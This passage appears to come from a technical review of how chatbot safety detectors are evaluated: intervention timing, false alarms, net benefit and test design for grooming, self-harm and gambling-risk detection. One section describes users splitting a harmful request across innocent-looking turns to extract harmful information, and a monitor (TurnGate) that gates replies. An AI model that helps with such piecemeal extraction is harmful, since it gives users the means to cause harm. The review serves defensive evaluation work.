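Labeling every message is slow, and labeling grooming conversations exposes annotators to distressing material. *ParetoMIL* describes a way to learn which messages matter from labels on whole conversations. The method treats a conversation as a bag of messages, at least one of which explains the label, and learns to score each message accordingly. A single setting controls how much accuracy the system gives up for an earlier alert. However, the estimated risk can never fall, so a reassuring answer to a direct question would have no effect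 on it. That might be acceptable in a fraud detector but would be a serious fault in a chatbot that asks users whether they are safe.

*When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related method and shows why the problem is hard. Three language models read conversations and automated tasks that ended in failure, such as unresolved customer complaints, and rated how relevant each turn was to the failure. Only 5–11% of turns received a high rating, and the first of these came, on average, between 59% and 84% of the way through.

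A common training method gives every partial conversation the label of the final outcome, which teaches the system that the opening greeting of a failed conversation is already a warning. On customer support chats, adding scores for individual turns raised the best accuracy from 70% to 81% with the same simple stopping rule. The separate rule that decides when to alert tries to maximize

α × reward for accuracy − (1 − α) × cost of delay

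where the operator can change α without retraining. Changing α moves the alerts earlier or later, but it can't make a miss worse than a false alarm, because the reward for accuracy treats the two as equally bad.

The relevance ratings are also affected by hindsight, because the models had access to how each conversation ended. Baidya and colleagues therefore treat the ratings as descriptive, not causal. Clinicians who mark when an intervention was warranted face the same problem, since a remark about poor sleep looks ominous to someone who has read the disclosure ten messages later. Showing clinicians one message at a time, and recording their judgment before they see the next, would give a fairer standard.

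### A target turn and matched harmless conversations

*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise definition of the right time to intervene when a user spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. It is the first turn at which the chatbot's reply would give the user enough information to cause harm. Because this depends on the reply, the right turn can differ between chatbots even when the user's messages are the same. The paper's system, TurnGate, reads each reply before the user sees it and either lets it through or ends the conversation.

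Shen and colleagues give each outcome a separate reward or penalty: letting a harmless conversation finish, stopping a harmless conversation, stopping a harmful one exactly at the target, stopping it too early, and stopping it too late or not at all. They tested this on harmful conversations and, as in the tests of Recast, on matched harmless ones, which used similar technical language for innocent purposes.

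| Training | Harmless conversations allowed to finish | Harmful: stopped at the target | Harmful: too early | Harmful: missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels for whole conversations | 61% | 28% | 63% | 9% |
| Labels for target turns | 84% | 34% | 28% | 38% |
| TurnGate (target turns, then rewards for timing) | 83% | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The model that learned from whole conversations missed the fewest harmful ones, but it usually stopped them too early and stopped 39% of the harmless ones. TurnGate missed half as many harmful conversations as the model that learned only from target turns. Most of that reduction came from stopping more conversations too early. The share stopped too early rose by 13 percentage points, while the share stopped at the target turn rose by 7. Shen and colleagues' summary scores can give partial credit for early stops, so readers need the separate figures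 to see this.

TurnGate stopped 17% of the matched harmless conversations, a rate that would be unacceptable in ordinary use. The rate for conversations about recipes or homework is probably much lower, because the researchers chose harmless conversations that were hard to tell from harmful ones. A developer needs to test a detector on matched conversations to find out whether it can distinguish harmful conversations from similar harmless ones, and on ordinary conversations to predict how many users it will wrongly interrupt.

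Target turns can also be used for users in danger. Ending a conversation is a single intervention, so one target is enough, but an escalation ladder needs a target for each step, because a question may be warranted at message 6 and an alert to a friend only at message 15. The test should also penalize an early question and an early police visit very differently.

Thompson and Errecalde reached a similar conclusion from the gambling task in MentalRiskES. Every user in their data already gambled to some extent, and systems had to separate those at high risk from those at low risk. This meant recognizing when a user had crossed from one level of concern to a higher one, rather than finding the first sign of a problem as early detection usually does, and no label marked that point. Even the best entry had an average F1 of only 0.57 across the two groups. Three of their models wrongly flagged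 the same 22 users, many of whom wrote about betting and their feelings over wins and losses. They suspect that the labels may not separate the two levels clearly.

They also argue that some false alarms are worse than others. Flagging someone on almost no evidence may be a more serious error than flagging someone later, after ambiguous signs, when some preventive help might be reasonable anyway. ERDE gives both the same penalty. To judge late alerts more fairly, they suggest setting θ separately for each user, based on that person's behavior. This would be an improvement if clinicians set the values before seeing any system's results. Otherwise, a developer could choose values that reduce the penalty for their system's delays.

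The criticism applies strongly to mental health chatbots, since many of their users are distressed when they arrive. A detector that flags distress would be right about nearly everyone, so the company would learn very little from it. The test should measure whether the system detects when a user gets worse.

### Net benefit and decision curves

ERDE and F1 both fix how bad a false alarm is without asking what the alarm leads to. In 2006 the statisticians Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a score for medical predictions that uses the action threshold instead. If T is the threshold for an intervention,

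net benefit = (correct flags − false alarms × T / (1 − T)) / number of conversations

T / (1 − T) equals the ratio H/B from the threshold formula. At a threshold of 10%, it is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one correct flag.

In this example, 100 of 100,000 conversations involve danger. A sensitive detector catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others, or 999. A strict detector catches 60 and wrongly flags 0.1%, or about 100. The table gives the net benefit per 100,000 conversations, so a score of 70 is as good as helping 70 people in danger with no false alarms.

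| Intervention and threshold | Sensitive detector | Strict detector | Flag everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask directly (0.5%) | 85 | 59 | −402 |
| Offer a crisis line (2%) | 70 | 58 | −1,939 |
| Alert the chosen contact (10%) | −21 | 49 | −11,000 |
| Call emergency services (50%) | −909 | −40 | −99,800 |

Flagging no one always has a net benefit of zero. The sensitive detector is better for asking questions and offering crisis lines, but using it to alert contacts would do more harm than good. The strict detector is good enough for alerting contacts, but neither detector is good enough for calling emergency services without further checks. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, usually with lines for flagging everyone and flagging no one. Here the two detectors' curves cross at a threshold of about 3.2%, so people who disagree about the exact threshold for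 offering a crisis line may still agree on which detector to use.

Net benefit depends on the base rate, and most test collections contain far more danger than real traffic does. A developer can correct for this by calculating it from the detector's error rates:

net benefit = base rate × recall − (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate × T / (1 − T)

If the share of depressed users in eRisk's 2026 data was the same as in 2025, about 11%, Chiu's results imply a false alarm rate of about 2%. If only one user in 1,000 were depressed, the net benefit per 100,000 users would be 23 for offering a crisis line and −163 for alerting a contact, despite Chiu's precision of 0.80.

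The standard formula doesn't account for timing, but a developer can include it by counting each correct flag only for the benefit that remains when the flag is raised. Suppose that the sensitive detector is always ten messages late and that a user in danger has a 5% chance of coming to harm before each message. Only 60% of the benefit would remain, and the detector's score for offering a crisis line would fall from 70 to 34. The strict detector would still score 58 if it had no delay. Unlike ERDE-50, this version rewards speed only to the extent that speed prevents harm.

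Its weakness is that it requires an estimate of the chance of harm, which nobody has measured for chatbot users. A developer can at least publish the result for several values. If the same detector performs best at 0.1%, 1% and 5%, the uncertainty doesn't affect which detector to choose.

### What a sound test reports

Developers who test timing should report the rate of false alarms per harmless conversation and the share of flags expected to be correct at a realistic base rate. That share depends on the mix of cases in the test. When An and colleagues removed most of the normal conversations from theirs, SCoRL's precision rose from 48% to 82%, although the detector had not changed. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm.

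Those conversations must be separate from the ones the developer used to build the system. Chiu's learned stopping rule scored 0.027 on ERDE-50 in validation and 0.07 in the official test. Chiu attributes part of the difference to changes between the 2025 and 2026 data. A chatbot's users will also change.

The most useful measure of delay is the cumulative percentage of all dangerous conversations, including missed ones, in which the system has intervened by a given message. For example, it might have intervened in 40% of them by the message at which clinicians considered intervention warranted, in 60% within two more messages, and in 75% by the end. These percentages don't improve when the system misses the slow cases, whereas the median delay over correct alerts can. The report should also count premature interventions separately for each step of the escalation ladder.

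The same figures are needed for each group of users, such as teenagers, speakers of different languages and people who write fiction, but small samples make this difficult. In Chiu's validation data, the learned rule caught 17 of 20 depressed users, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 62% to 97%. Splitting those 20 users by age or language would leave too few in each group to give a useful estimate.

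Matched harmless conversations should include the people a detector is most likely to confuse with users in danger, such as Chiu's empathetic writers, a novelist writing a despairing character, a nurse asking about overdoses, and someone describing a crisis they recovered from years ago. Each conversation should resemble a dangerous one in length and wording, so that the detector can't succeed by counting words.

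The test also has to cover what the user received. A flag at the right message doesn't help if the chatbot answers with a phone number the user has already refused, or if the alert waits for hours in a review queue. Most detector tests stop at the flag. OpenAI's tests of its safety summaries did grade the replies, but the company published no false alarm rate. Replaying old transcripts can't show how the user would have responded to a different reply. Simulated users, like those in SIM-VAIL, can respond to the new reply, and clinicians can judge whether it suited the person. For alerts that leave the chat, the company should record when the classifier flagged the conversation, when a reviewer decided and when the contact received the message, and measure the delay until the contact received it.
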